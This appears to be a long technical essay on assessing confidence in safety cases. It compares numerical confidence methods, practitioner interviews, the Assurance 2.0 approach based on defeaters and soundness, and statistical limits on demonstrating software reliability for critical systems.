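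A better defence would be to fix the weights. If the subclaim that was split keeps half of the total weight, shared among its parts, the average stays at 72.5% however many parts there are. Graydon and Holloway note that proponents who averaged over hazards weighted every hazard equally in their examples, even though some hazards are much more dangerous than others, and otherwise said nothing about how to choose weights. Sensible weights would solve the problem of splitting but not the problem of the weak subclaim, because a claim that needs both subclaims to be true can't be more than 50% probable if one of them is at 50%.

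Methods that multiply can err in the other direction and understate confidence. Graydon and Holloway applied Cyra and Górski's method to a system with twenty hazards. The assessor was certain that the developers had dealt with four of them, had very high confidence about thirteen and had high confidence about three. The method gave "very low confidence" that the system was safe. It gave the same result for a second system, where the assessor was certain about nineteen hazards but had almost no support for the twentieth. A board that rejected the second system because of this result would also have to reject the first. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this criticism, which is one reason they no longer recommend multiplication for general use.

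### A hazard list that hardly matters

Zhao and colleagues build a standard pattern of Bayesian network for every step of an argument. In their example, the argument is that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B. This argument holds only if the list of hazards is complete, and the assessor enters her confidence in that as a separate input. Graydon and Holloway changed only this input. The last column of the table gives the result of Bloomfield and Rushby's rule, which multiplies the combined confidence in the two hazard claims (90%) by the confidence in the list.

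| Confidence that the list is complete | Confidence in safety, Zhao and colleagues' network | Confidence in safety, by multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% | 89.9% |
| 85% (original example) | 89.460% | 76.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% | 0.09% |

With the network, an assessor who has almost no faith in the hazard list is still 86% confident that the system is safe. The results lie on a straight line, from 86.4% when the list is certainly incomplete to 90% when it is certainly complete. The network therefore treats an overlooked hazard as almost harmless. (Bloomfield and Rushby give the lowest input as 0.01%, for which their rule yields 0.009%, but the published 86.404% fits 0.1%.)

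Bloomfield and Rushby add that they would reject the last case as unsound before scoring it. They consider their figures appropriate and blame the network's odd behaviour on the use of one generic pattern for every argument.

Their figures do respond to the hazard list, but the lowest one is strange in its own way. Taken literally as a degree of belief, 0.09% means that the assessor is 99.91% sure the system is *unsafe*, and her only reason is that she distrusts a list. A system can be safe even if nobody has written down all its hazards. A fuller calculation would be:

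confidence in safety = 0.90 × *c* + *s* × (1 − *c*)

Here *c* is her confidence that the list is complete, and *s* is the chance that the system is safe if the list is incomplete. The network in effect sets *s* at 86.4%, and multiplication sets it at zero. If she thinks *s* is 50%, the three answers are about 90%, 84% and 50%. The result for a poor hazard list depends almost entirely on *s*, but neither method uses her estimate of it. Multiplication at least gives a safe minimum, which may be what a cautious board wants.

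The SERENE project, which published a manual on Bayesian networks for safety, offered another generic pattern that caused trouble. It estimates how often a system fails and how severe its failures are, and then combines the two. Graydon and Holloway invented two systems with the same four failure frequencies and the same four severities. The worst failure, with a severity of a billion, has a frequency of one in a billion in the good system and one in a thousand in the bad one. Multiplying each failure's frequency by its severity and adding the results gives a risk of about one for the good system and about a million for the bad one. The SERENE pattern gives them identical scores because it discards the information about which frequency belongs to which severity before combining them.

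### What practitioners make of the numbers

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who write and review safety cases for real systems. (Simon Diemert later designed Certus.) They invited 29 people, mostly through their own professional networks, and held the interviews by video, using a fixed list of questions with room for follow-up. The participants had worked in system assurance for an average of 16 years, in industries including cars, aviation, defence and rail. Two analysts labelled the transcripts separately, then discussed their disagreements.

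All 19 participants had relied on review by colleagues or independent reviewers. Twelve had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. Only two had applied a numerical method to a real system, although another thirteen knew that such methods existed. Thirteen of the 19 had a negative opinion of numerical methods, one had a positive opinion, and five had no opinion or gave no clear answer.

Some participants didn't know whether the methods worked. One imagined telling a regulator that the company was 86% confident its system wouldn't harm anyone, and expected the regulator to ask how the company had proved it. Another thought people can understand an engineering process very well and still be unable to turn that understanding into a number.

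Ten participants said that a calculated result is hard to interpret. Diemert and colleagues give the example of a calculated confidence of 0.82. It isn't clear whether that is enough to deploy a system, or whether it would be enough if further work raised it to 0.87. Graydon and Holloway had similarly complained that few proponents explain what decision should follow from a given figure.

The work involved is another obstacle. An argument for an industrial system can have around 500 nodes, and Hobbs and Lloyd's Bayesian method needs two inputs per node, so someone has to make about a thousand judgements. One participant doubted that managers would delay a project to do this.

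These interviews help explain why hardly anyone uses the methods, but are weak evidence about whether the methods are accurate. Eleven of the thirteen critics knew about numerical methods but had never used one on a real system. Of the two interviewees who had used one, one was favourable and the other's opinion was unclear. The favourable one found that experts give useful answers when they can react to a starting figure, even an arbitrary one. Diemert and colleagues also warn that their sample may not represent the profession.

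The participants also thought their usual methods were open to criticism. One felt that people trust peer review more than they should. If so, this weakens Bloomfield and Rushby's reply, which relies on reviewers to catch the bad proof in a case with twenty-one hazards.

### False precision

Graydon and Holloway think a numerical method may be more dangerous than an equally unproven verbal one, because readers are more likely to believe numbers. The figure of 89.460% in the hazard-list example has five significant digits, though one of its inputs was a guess of 85%. Some of the practitioners said more bluntly that a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number.

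The usual example is the Challenger disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby call the managers' risk estimates "unjustifiably precise". The managers weren't using any of the twelve methods, so the disaster provides little evidence about how accurate those methods are. But it shows that people in a meeting can give more weight to a figure than to a well-founded worry that nobody has quantified.

Rounding the figure or replacing it with a word would make it look more modest, but wouldn't correct it if it was wrong. Zeng and colleagues' method reports one of five grades, from very low to very high confidence. Graydon and Holloway tried it on engine software with four safety requirements. When there was strong evidence that the software met all four, the method assigned 98.8% of belief to "very high confidence" that the software was acceptable. When confidence in one of the four requirements was very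 low, it still assigned 97.3%, so the reported grade stayed the same.

Supporters of numbers can fairly answer that words also mislead, as "fair chance" did before the Bay of Pigs. A board that receives only "very high" or only "97.3%" cannot tell that one requirement lacks evidence.

### Listing the doubts that remain

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a measure based on counting resolved doubts. As Diemert and colleagues describe it, the assessors list every defeater they can think of and record how many they have resolved. If they have resolved two of three, they write 2|3 and read it as "two out of three". Goodenough and colleagues call this a Baconian probability, but it isn't a probability in the ordinary sense and shouldn't be converted to 67%. The idea is that people become more confident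 in a claim as they think of reasons to doubt it and then remove those reasons. The measure doesn't specify how much more confident they should be.

In the cyber example, the earlier doubts about the emergency shutdown protocol were how realistic the test was and how staff behave under pressure. The assessors might add a third, whether an alarm at night will reach anyone. If they resolve all but the doubt about staff, they have 2|3, and the list shows which question is still open, so a director can ask about it. In the example with twenty-one hazards, the assessors would have 20|21 and the name of the hazard with the faulty proof.

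The list of doubts is more useful than the count, which has some of the same faults as the calculated figures. The count gives a trivial doubt as much weight as a fatal one. It also depends on how finely people divide their doubts, since splitting the resolved doubt into ten turns 1|2 into 10|11. And when a team looks harder and finds a new problem, the count goes from 3|3 to 3|4, although the system is no worse and the team knows more about it.

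The practitioners who had used defeaters generally valued them, but had no clear rule for when to stop looking for them. They also noticed that an author can often reword an ordinary claim as a defeater and then "resolve" it, which makes the case look stronger than it is. Specialists disagree on whether resolving a defeater should add to confidence or only restore the confidence that the defeater took away.

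The best evidence for looking for defeaters came from one participant whose organisation had already produced a safety case for each release of its product. When the team started looking for reasons to doubt these arguments, it found about 25 problems it had missed, around a dozen of which were hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, with no comparison group, but it concerns real problems in real safety cases. The team found the problems by searching for them, and would have found them without counting anything.

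### An experiment that would answer the critics

A supporter of calculation could accept every counterexample and still argue that the methods beat unaided judgement on ordinary arguments. Graydon and Holloway agree that this is possible, but note that showing it would take a study of typical analysts applying the methods to typical arguments. They suggest three lines of research.

The simplest test is to give several people the same argument and see whether a method leads them to similar figures. A method that always gave "medium" would pass, so this test can only rule methods out. Researchers could also describe one system to several people and have each write a safety argument for it. The arguments would differ, but if they were all acceptable, the calculated confidence shouldn't differ much. This would catch methods that are too sensitive to how an author divides the hazards. The most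 convincing test would be to check whether systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents, but accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential, so collecting enough data would take many years.

A controlled experiment would be quicker. Researchers could take a set of realistic arguments and plant a flaw in half of them, such as one bad proof among twenty good ones, or a subclaim that deserves only 60% confidence. Three groups of practising assessors would then decide which systems to accept. The first would review the arguments in the usual way, the second would also calculate confidence, and the third would judge soundness before calculating, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. If calculation helps, the second and third groups should reject more of the flawed arguments than the first, without rejecting more of the good ones. The experiment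 would also show how often assessors find the bad proof when they judge soundness.

To test the probabilities, researchers would need claims whose truth they can later establish. "This program contains no unreachable code" might be one such claim, if a more thorough analysis could settle it afterwards. If the method is accurate, about 20 out of 200 such claims with a calculated confidence of 90% should turn out to be false. Higher figures are harder to test. Among a thousand claims, a researcher would expect one to be false if the right figure is 99.9% and ten if it is 99%, so it takes hundreds of claims to tell the two apart. Nobody is likely to have hundreds of settled top claims about catastrophic risk. Even if a method did well on smaller claims, a board would have to assume that it works equally well for the top claim.

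## The view that soundness comes first and probability serves less critical systems

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and assessing safety cases, gives a board another way to judge a safety case when it has to decide before anyone runs such experiments. The assessors search for defeaters, judge whether the argument is sound, and only then assign probabilities to its claims. A high probability can't make up for a failure at an earlier stage.

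An assessor can aim a defeater at a claim, at the reasoning in a step or at a piece of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby's prototype software then marks the affected claim, and every claim that depends on it, as "unsupported". In the example with twenty-one hazards, one bad proof hardly changed the averaged figure for the top claim, but in Assurance 2.0 a defeater against that proof leaves the top claim unsupported until someone deals with the defeater. Even a correct defeater doesn't make the claim false. In the cyber example, evidence that staff ignore the shutdown protocol under pressure would undermine the seven-day limit, but the AI system might still be harmless.

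Developers can respond to a defeater by showing that it is mistaken, or by changing the argument or the system. They can also accept it as a residual doubt, a known doubt they leave in place because they judge its risk to be small. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to look for defeaters from the start, to guard against confirmation bias. They would judge the search as engineers judge a hazard analysis, by the method's track record and how carefully people did the work, and not by the number of defeaters found.

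Bloomfield and Rushby prefer every step of an argument to be deductive, meaning that the claim must be true if its subclaims and side-claim are. If the subclaims only suggest the claim, the step contains an unstated doubt, which they would rather make explicit. Real arguments can't always meet this ideal, so they ask developers to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Software can check that every branch of the argument ends in evidence or an assumption, but people have to judge whether the reasons for each step are good enough.

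In both 2022 and 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby put probability last but were flexible about the order of the earlier steps. In 2022 they wrote that assessors could check the logic and resolve the defeaters in any order. In 2025 they put logic before defeaters in one passage and defeaters before logic in another.

### When to stop looking for doubts

People could look for defeaters forever, so Bloomfield and Rushby use indefeasibility, an idea from the philosophy of knowledge, as their stopping rule. A case is indefeasible when its support is so strong, and people have considered the objections so thoroughly, that no credible new information would change the decision.

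A sound case doesn't require the developers to remove every doubt. Suppose they design a system to withstand two faults, and experience suggests that two is enough. A third fault is always possible. A reviewer who points this out could change the decision if nobody had considered it, but tells the developers nothing new if they have already thought about the risk and accepted it.

But nobody can examine information that hasn't turned up yet, so an assessor can only judge whether the search was good enough to make an important surprise unlikely. That judgment is a degree of belief, even if she never writes down a number. She can easily be wrong, as the team whose safety cases had about 25 overlooked problems found out.

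Indefeasibility also requires a thorough understanding of the system. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say that justified confidence needs a near-complete understanding of how a system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. They mainly have in mind systems such as flight controls, whose engineers can explain why the design meets its requirements. They warn that systems built with machine learning may lack the structure needed for such an explanation. An alternative is to design the system so that the poorly understood component needs little or no trust. The safety case could then rest largely on a simpler monitor that checks the component's behaviour, provided the monitor can catch every dangerous failure.

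### Strong evidence and probable claims

At the leaves of the argument, assessors have to decide whether the evidence justifies the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby separate the claim about what somebody measured, such as how much of the code the tests exercised, from the claim about what the measurement means, such as that the program contains no unreachable code.

They use a story from the Second World War to illustrate the danger of conflating the two. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But this evidence came only from planes that had survived, so it showed where a plane could be hit and still get home. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended putting armour where there were no holes.

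To weigh evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby use confirmation measures, which express how far the evidence supports a claim. One of them comes from the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

Good's measure = log [ P(E given C) ÷ P(E given not C) ]

Here *E* is the evidence and *C* is the claim. If the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, the measure is zero and the evidence is worthless. The ratio inside the brackets is the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds of the claim, so with base-10 logarithms, a measure of 1 means the odds have gone up tenfold.

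Suppose someone draws a card from a shuffled pack and truthfully reports that it is an ace. The claim is that the card is the ace of hearts. If the claim is true, the report is certain. If it is false, three of the 51 other cards are aces, so the chance of the report is 3 in 51, or 1 in 17. Good's measure is therefore log 17, or about 1.23. This is fairly strong evidence, yet the claim has only a 1 in 4 chance of being true, because the card is equally likely to be any of the four aces.

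The table compares the card with two other examples that Bloomfield and Rushby use. One is a medical test that detects every case of a disease but gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people, in a population where 1% have the disease. The other is the software that passed its tests.

| Claim and evidence | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance of the evidence if it is false | Good's measure | Probability before | Probability after |
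|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ace of hearts, given an ace | 100% | 5.9% | 1.23 | 1.9% | 25% |
| Disease, given a positive test | 100% | 10% | 1.00 | 1% | 9.2% |
| Correct software, given a pass | 98.53% | 33.07% | 0.47 | 98.51% | 99.49% |

The software claim has by far the highest final probability and the weakest evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use the weight of the evidence to judge soundness, and use the final probability only afterwards, to calculate confidence.

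An assessor who looked only at the weight would also make mistakes. If she accepted every claim with a measure of at least 1, she would accept that the patient has the disease, which is 91% likely to be wrong, and reject the software. Bloomfield and Rushby deal with the card example by requiring support for each part of a combined claim, and the report supports "ace" but not "hearts". This requirement doesn't rule out the disease claim, which has no such parts. To accept a premise as true, the assessor has to consider both how probable it is and how much the evidence has added, so she has to make some judgement of probability before she can judge soundness.

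The choice of measure also matters, because a threshold that suits one measure may be useless for another. Keynes's measure is the logarithm of the ratio of the claim's probability after the evidence to its probability before. If evidence moves an expert from 50% to 90%, Keynes's measure is 0.26, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "rather lukewarm", while Good's is 0.95. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the various measures to agree when the evidence is strong, but they disagree when the expert is already confident, as engineers often are. If evidence moves the expert from 90% to 99.9%, Good's measure is 2.05 but Keynes's is only 0.05, and even a conclusive proof could hardly raise Keynes's further.

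Bloomfield and Rushby don't require a fixed numerical threshold, and they allow assessors to apply the ideas informally. Good's measure may be most useful for making assessors consider how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false.

The same reasoning helps an assessor choose what evidence to collect next. After one successful round of tests, another success is expected, so it adds little. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure of a claim. She thinks a second round of similar tests has a 99% chance of success if the claim is true and a 94% chance if it is false. A success would raise her confidence only to about 81%. Static analysis, in which a program examines the code without running it, might have a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. A clean result would raise her confidence from 80% to 95%.

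### What the probabilities are for

Soundness is a yes-or-no verdict. If the developers of a sound case switch to a less demanding kind of testing and lower their evidence threshold accordingly, the case may still be sound, but its top claim warrants less confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby use probability to express this difference in confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby write in their 2022 report (revised May 2024) that "the primary uses for probabilistic valuations are with less critical systems", where developers trade effort against confidence, and in assessing residual doubts. A probabilistic valuation is the set of probabilities an assessor gets by carrying confidence in the evidence up through the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using these probabilities to find weak parts of an argument and decide where to focus effort.

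### Adding up residual doubts

If every step is deductive, every piece of evidence supports its claim and all the reasoning applies to the system in question, then the top claim is true. It can be false only if something has gone wrong in at least one of these respects. Bloomfield and Rushby derive a limit from this:

P(claim is false) ≤ P(a step leaves something out) + P(evidence is misleading) + P(reasoning doesn't apply)

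The first term includes the possibility of a third fault. The second includes, for example, a static analysis warning that a human reviewer wrongly dismissed as a false alarm. The third covers a step whose justification isn't fully convincing. If the assessors suspect that a step is wrong, however, they have to settle the matter and can't leave it as a residual doubt. The limit holds only if they have identified all the doubts, because it doesn't cover problems that nobody has thought of.

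Bloomfield and Rushby then grade each doubt by its risk, meaning its likelihood multiplied by the harm it could cause. A significant doubt is too risky to leave in place. A minor doubt is tolerable alone, and a group of minor doubts is manageable if their combined risk is low enough. Negligible doubts don't matter even in large numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby say that ten static analysis warnings needing human review might be acceptable, but a hundred might not. If each dismissed warning has a 0.1% chance of hiding a critical fault, ten add at most 1% to the doubt about the system, and a hundred add at most 10%.

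Estimating the harm is often harder than counting the warnings, because it may not be known what a hidden bug would do. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the best available evidence might be statistics on how often human reviewers make mistakes.

The treatment of residual doubts also departs from the official order, in which soundness comes before probability. Assessors ignore these doubts when they judge soundness because they consider the risk small. But they can't know the risk is small without estimating likelihoods, so they need some rough probabilities before they reach a verdict. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) also allow a more explicit treatment, in which assessors give each residual doubt a number and carry it up the argument with the other numbers.

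### Less evidence where there is less risk

Graduated assurance means requiring less evidence and rigour for the parts of a system that pose less risk. DO-178C does this for aircraft software with levels from A, the most critical, to E. Bloomfield and Rushby report that it sets 71 objectives for level A. Standards for cars and industrial control systems also have graded levels.

One of the reductions is at Level D. High-level requirements state what the software should do, and low-level requirements describe how in enough detail to write the code. At Levels A to C, developers need both, so they can check the code against the low-level requirements and the low-level requirements against the high-level ones. At Level D, they need only the high-level requirements, so the argument has to connect the code to them in one large step, which is cheaper but less convincing.

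Assurance 2.0 still requires a sound argument for less critical systems. Developers may save money by lowering some thresholds for evidence and rigour, and Bloomfield and Rushby want a numerical estimate of confidence to help decide which reductions are reasonable.

### Is a relative figure enough?

Bloomfield and Rushby's older rules gave very low figures for the top claim, and they warned readers not to take the absolute values literally. They argued that the figures are always low for the same reasons, so assessors can still use them to compare a cheaper safety case with a more expensive one. For less critical systems, this comparison may be all a developer needs.

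A difference of two percentage points in an assessor's estimates can reverse this comparison. Suppose she gives the single large step at Level D a confidence of 94%. If she gives each of the two smaller steps at Level C 98%, their product is 96%, and the extra work seems worthwhile. If she gives each 96%, the product is 92%, and the more expensive case looks worse. Bloomfield and Rushby let her adjust the result for the strength of the justification, but then the ranking depends on her adjustment as much as on the calculation.

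Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the better case is worth its price. Suppose a false claim would cost a company $1 million, and further evidence costing $20,000 would halve the doubt. If the doubt falls from 10% to 5%, the expected saving is $50,000 and the company should buy the evidence. If it falls from 1% to 0.5%, the saving is only $5,000. Deciding how much effort to spend on greater confidence therefore requires a realistic estimate of the doubt. A relative figure is enough for choosing between two ways of spending the same budget.

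### Does the most critical system need a number?

One argument for confining probability to less critical systems is that developers owe the most critical ones their maximum effort, whatever the estimated probability. If nobody is going to relax the requirements for these systems, developers have no trade-offs to make using probabilities.

However, even maximum effort has limits. The highest level of DO-178C is a finite list of objectives that somebody judged sufficient. A team with a fixed budget still has to choose between more testing and a better hazard analysis, and Bloomfield and Rushby themselves consider probabilities useful for distributing effort across a case. The board also has to decide whether to deploy the system at all, and it can't decide that from the developers' effort alone, because their best may not be good enough.

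A better argument is that nobody can credibly assess the confidence that the most critical systems would need. If engineers assume that a faulty aircraft system will certainly fail, meeting the usual target for catastrophic failures would take 99.9999999% confidence that the system has no critical faults. Bloomfield and Rushby call this "completely implausible", although they don't give it as a reason for their guidance. No assessor has the experience to tell that figure from 99.999%.

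This is a good reason to reject very precise claims of confidence, but it doesn't rule out rough ones. In the same report, Bloomfield and Rushby explain the safety record of airliners, which are among the most critical systems, with a model that starts from confidence of just over 90% that a system has no critical faults and adds experience of failure-free operation. It may be hard to reach even 90% with their calculations, so they expect people to make the final judgement from many considerations, but that judgement still has to include a probability for the model.

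Another objection to the guidance is that decision-makers most need a statement of risk when the possible harm is greatest. In the earlier calculation of overall risk, a 1% doubt about the argument accounted for most of the risk. A board told only that the argument was sound and that its risk estimate was one in a million would be badly misinformed.

Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to finish with a "sentencing statement" explaining whether they judge the system adequately safe and why. In it, the assessors confirm that they understand the system and the decision, have followed the reasoning from evidence to claim, have explored doubts and have considered what evidence could prove them wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby say the statement should also cover the probabilistic confidence of the argument, but their sample headings have no place for it.

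A rough figure would fill that gap. An assessor who can't tell 99.999% from 99.9999999% may still know that her doubt is closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million. She can then tell the board that most of the risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. The difficulty of assessing extreme confidence is therefore a reason to give the board a range rather than no probability.

### The wording of December 2025

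In their newer report, Bloomfield and Rushby call probabilistic assessment "useful in evaluating cost/confidence tradeoffs for different risk levels" and for checking the balance of confidence across an argument. Their summary no longer singles out less critical systems. Taken literally, the new wording includes the most critical level, since a developer has to compare the lower levels with it.

They don't present this as a change of policy. Logical indefeasibility and the search for defeaters remain their main criteria. But they now describe the stages as less separate, because a numerical assessment can reveal a problem that makes the assessors re-examine the logic. For instance, the assessors may have accepted an argument on the assumption that no more than two sensors will fail on a flight. If they then estimate that the chance of a third failure is too high to ignore, they have to reconsider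 whether the argument is sound.

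## The view that the probability belongs inside the claim

A safety case can claim that a nuclear reactor's shutdown system fails on fewer than one in a thousand demands (occasions when it has to work), and support that figure with test results and a statistical theory. A reviewer who distrusts the figure can ask how many tests the developers ran, how they chose them and whether the theory fits the system. If the case instead claims that the system "is safe" and the assessors say they are 95% confident, the reviewer has little to examine.

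Early nuclear protection systems were assessed in roughly this way. As Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, regulators seemed to presume that the system had faults, and extensive random testing then had to show that it would fail less than once in a thousand demands.

### What failure-free tests can support

If a system fails on each demand with probability *p*, and the demands are independent, its chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a system that fails once in a thousand demands, this chance falls to 5% after about 3,000 tests:

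0.999²⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.05

A system that fails once in a thousand demands or more often has at most a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. If a system does pass them all, engineers say they have 95% confidence that its failure probability is below one in a thousand. Strictly speaking, the 95% describes the test procedure, not anyone's belief. But an assessor who began by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely would also end up about 95% sure.

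The number of failure-free tests needed to support a claim is roughly three divided by the claimed failure probability. A claimed probability of one in ten thousand per demand requires about 30,000 failure-free demands. A claimed probability of one in a billion per hour requires about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years.

Even the modest claims depend on several conditions. The tests have to be a random sample of the demands the system will meet in use, the test oracle has to detect every failure, the software can't change during testing, and the test outcomes have to be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what happens when the outcomes may not be independent, and finds that a cautious assessor can become less confident as successes accumulate if the other evidence for the system is weak.

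### Why one in a billion is out of reach

The usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners is a probability of one in a billion per hour, which is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Each aircraft may also have many critical systems.

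They then ask what an observer with no prior opinion could conclude from a period of perfect operation. Under their model of ignorance, the answer is:

chance of surviving a further time *t* = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

Here *t*₀ is the failure-free time so far. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should give the system an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, and about one chance in a thousand of surviving another million. She can give it an even chance of surviving another billion hours only if she has already watched it run for a billion hours without a failure, unless she started with a strong belief in the system. Littlewood and Strigini show that if someone will test for only 1,000 hours and wants a median time to failure of a million hours, they must essentially believe in that figure before the tests begin.

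Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion from a different calculation. They calculated that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers would wait ten billion hours on average, or more than a million years, to see a single failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten.

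Developers also repair software as they test it, but extrapolating from the rate of improvement is of limited help, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analyse from a command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the current mean time to failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to six experimental programs and extended it to the aviation target. They estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

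Butler and Finelli allow an exception. If a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to reach the target in about 16 months. The exception doesn't apply to flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs every second.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence other than testing, such as mathematical proofs and a good record with earlier products. They thought combining all the evidence would justify slightly stronger claims but would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Even if engineers built a system that met the target, nobody would know until it had been in use for a very long time.

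One response is to judge the system on other grounds, as aviation does with guidelines for good practice. Another is to design the equipment around the computer so that the computer does not need to be so reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in ten thousand demands, so the plant also needed separate safety mechanisms. This arrangement seems more honest, because testers can check a claim of one in ten thousand. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all.

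### What the remaining doubt can do

Moving the probability into the claim doesn't remove the question of confidence. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that a system's failure probability is at most 0.001, and knows nothing more. In the worst case consistent with her belief, the system fails exactly once in a thousand demands if the claim is true and on every demand if it is false. The probability that it fails on the next demand is then:

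0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.051

That is about fifty times the rate in the claim, and nearly all of it comes from her 5% doubt. A stricter claim hardly helps if her doubt stays the same. Even if she were 95% sure that the system never fails, the worst case would still be 0.05. It would fall to 0.001 if she were 99.91% sure that the probability of failure is at most one in ten thousand. Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood, Povyakalo and Wright developed this kind of worst-case reasoning in their 2011 paper on conservative claims about software.

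The worst case assumes that the assessor knows nothing more. Suppose the assessor who treated every failure probability as equally likely has watched 3,000 successful tests. She too is 95% sure that the failure probability is at most 0.001, but her probability of failure on the next demand is only 1 in 3,002, or about 0.0003. This is roughly 150 times lower than the worst case, although both assessors would report the same claim with the same confidence.

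The difference lies in what the 5% doubt is about. The 3,000 tests have practically ruled out a system that fails often, so most of the remaining doubt concerns failure probabilities slightly above 0.001. But if the doubt is about whether the test rig behaves like the real reactor, the successes may be very weak evidence of how the system would perform, and 0.051 is a reasonable warning. A board that hears "95% confident of one in a thousand" should therefore ask how high the failure probability could be in the other 5%.

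### From freedom from faults to a rate of failure

The top claim of a software safety case is often that the software has no critical faults, meaning faults that could cause a critical failure. The claim doesn't include a failure rate, but an assessor can calculate one using the relation from the example of the two chemical-plant controllers. If *c* is the assessor's confidence in the claim, the probability of a failure on the next demand is (1 − *c*) times the probability that a faulty system fails, because fault-free software can't fail.

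This suggests a way to support a nuclear claim with fewer tests. The early regulators in effect set *c* at zero, so testing alone had to show that the system fails less than once in a thousand demands. If they had accepted a *c* of 90% from the rest of the safety case, testing would only have had to show that a faulty system fails less than once in a hundred demands. At the 95% confidence level, that takes about 300 tests instead of 3,000. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this version is simplified, because a full treatment has to justify separating an assessor's beliefs about the two quantities.

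Aviation regulators seem to make the opposite assumption, that a faulty system will certainly fail, which leads to the implausible 99.9999999% mentioned earlier. Bloomfield and Rushby get round this by returning to the wording of the regulations, which say that catastrophic failures must be "not anticipated to occur" during the operational life of all aircraft of one type. That is a statement about surviving many flights. If *q* is the probability that a faulty system fails on any one demand, the chance of surviving *n* independent demands is:

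P(survival) = *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The system is fault-free with probability *c*, in which case it survives however long people use it. If it is faulty, it has to get through every demand. The probability that it is faulty and still survives therefore shrinks towards zero as the number of demands, *n*, grows, but the total probability of survival never falls below *c*.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, show how useful this minimum can be. Suppose a system will face 10,000 demands in its life, and its owner wants to be 90% sure that it will never cause an accident. To argue this from a failure rate, the developers would have to show a rate of about one in 100,000 demands or better. To argue it from freedom from faults, they need only 90% confidence that there are none. The fault-freeness argument also carries over to another environment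 if the range of demands and the correct responses are the same, whereas a failure rate may not, because it depends on how often each kind of demand comes up.

But if ten types of aircraft each have a 90% chance of being free of critical faults, about one of them will have such a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo add that if the fault caused a failure on 1% of flights, most people would probably find the risk unacceptable. The safety case therefore needs evidence that even a faulty system would rarely fail, and failure-free operation can help provide it.

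### Conservative Bayesian inference

An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires the assessor to state how plausible she finds every value of *q* from 0 to 1. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that anyone can do this well, since software experts, unlike weather forecasters, seldom learn whether they were right.

Their solution is to ask her only for *c*, and then to use whatever belief about *q* gives the most pessimistic prediction. They call the result conservative because, if *c* is right and the demands are independent, no other belief about *q* can make the prediction worse. They prove that the worst belief puts all the doubt on one value of *q*. After *r* failure-free demands, the chance of getting through all *n* demands is then:

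[*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ] ÷ [*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)ʳ]

The worst value of *q* lies between 0 and 1. If *q* were 1, a faulty system would fail its first test, so a single success would prove the system fault-free. If *q* were close to 0, a faulty system would almost never fail and so would be almost harmless. The most dangerous fault causes failures rarely enough to have stayed hidden so far, but often enough to appear later.

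In this example, a system with *c* = 0.9 has handled 1,000 demands without failure and will face 10,000 in all. The table shows how the prediction for the remaining 9,000 depends on how often a faulty system would fail.

| Failure probability if faulty | Chance that a faulty system survives the first 1,000 | Chance that it survives all 10,000 | Predicted chance of surviving the remaining 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
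| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | practically zero | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% | 96.1% |
| 1 in 3,800 | 77% | 7% | 92.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | 94.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 99.1% |

The lowest prediction is 92.9%, for a faulty system that fails about once in 3,800 demands. The assessor can therefore be at least 92.9% sure that the system will survive its remaining demands, without stating her beliefs about *q*.

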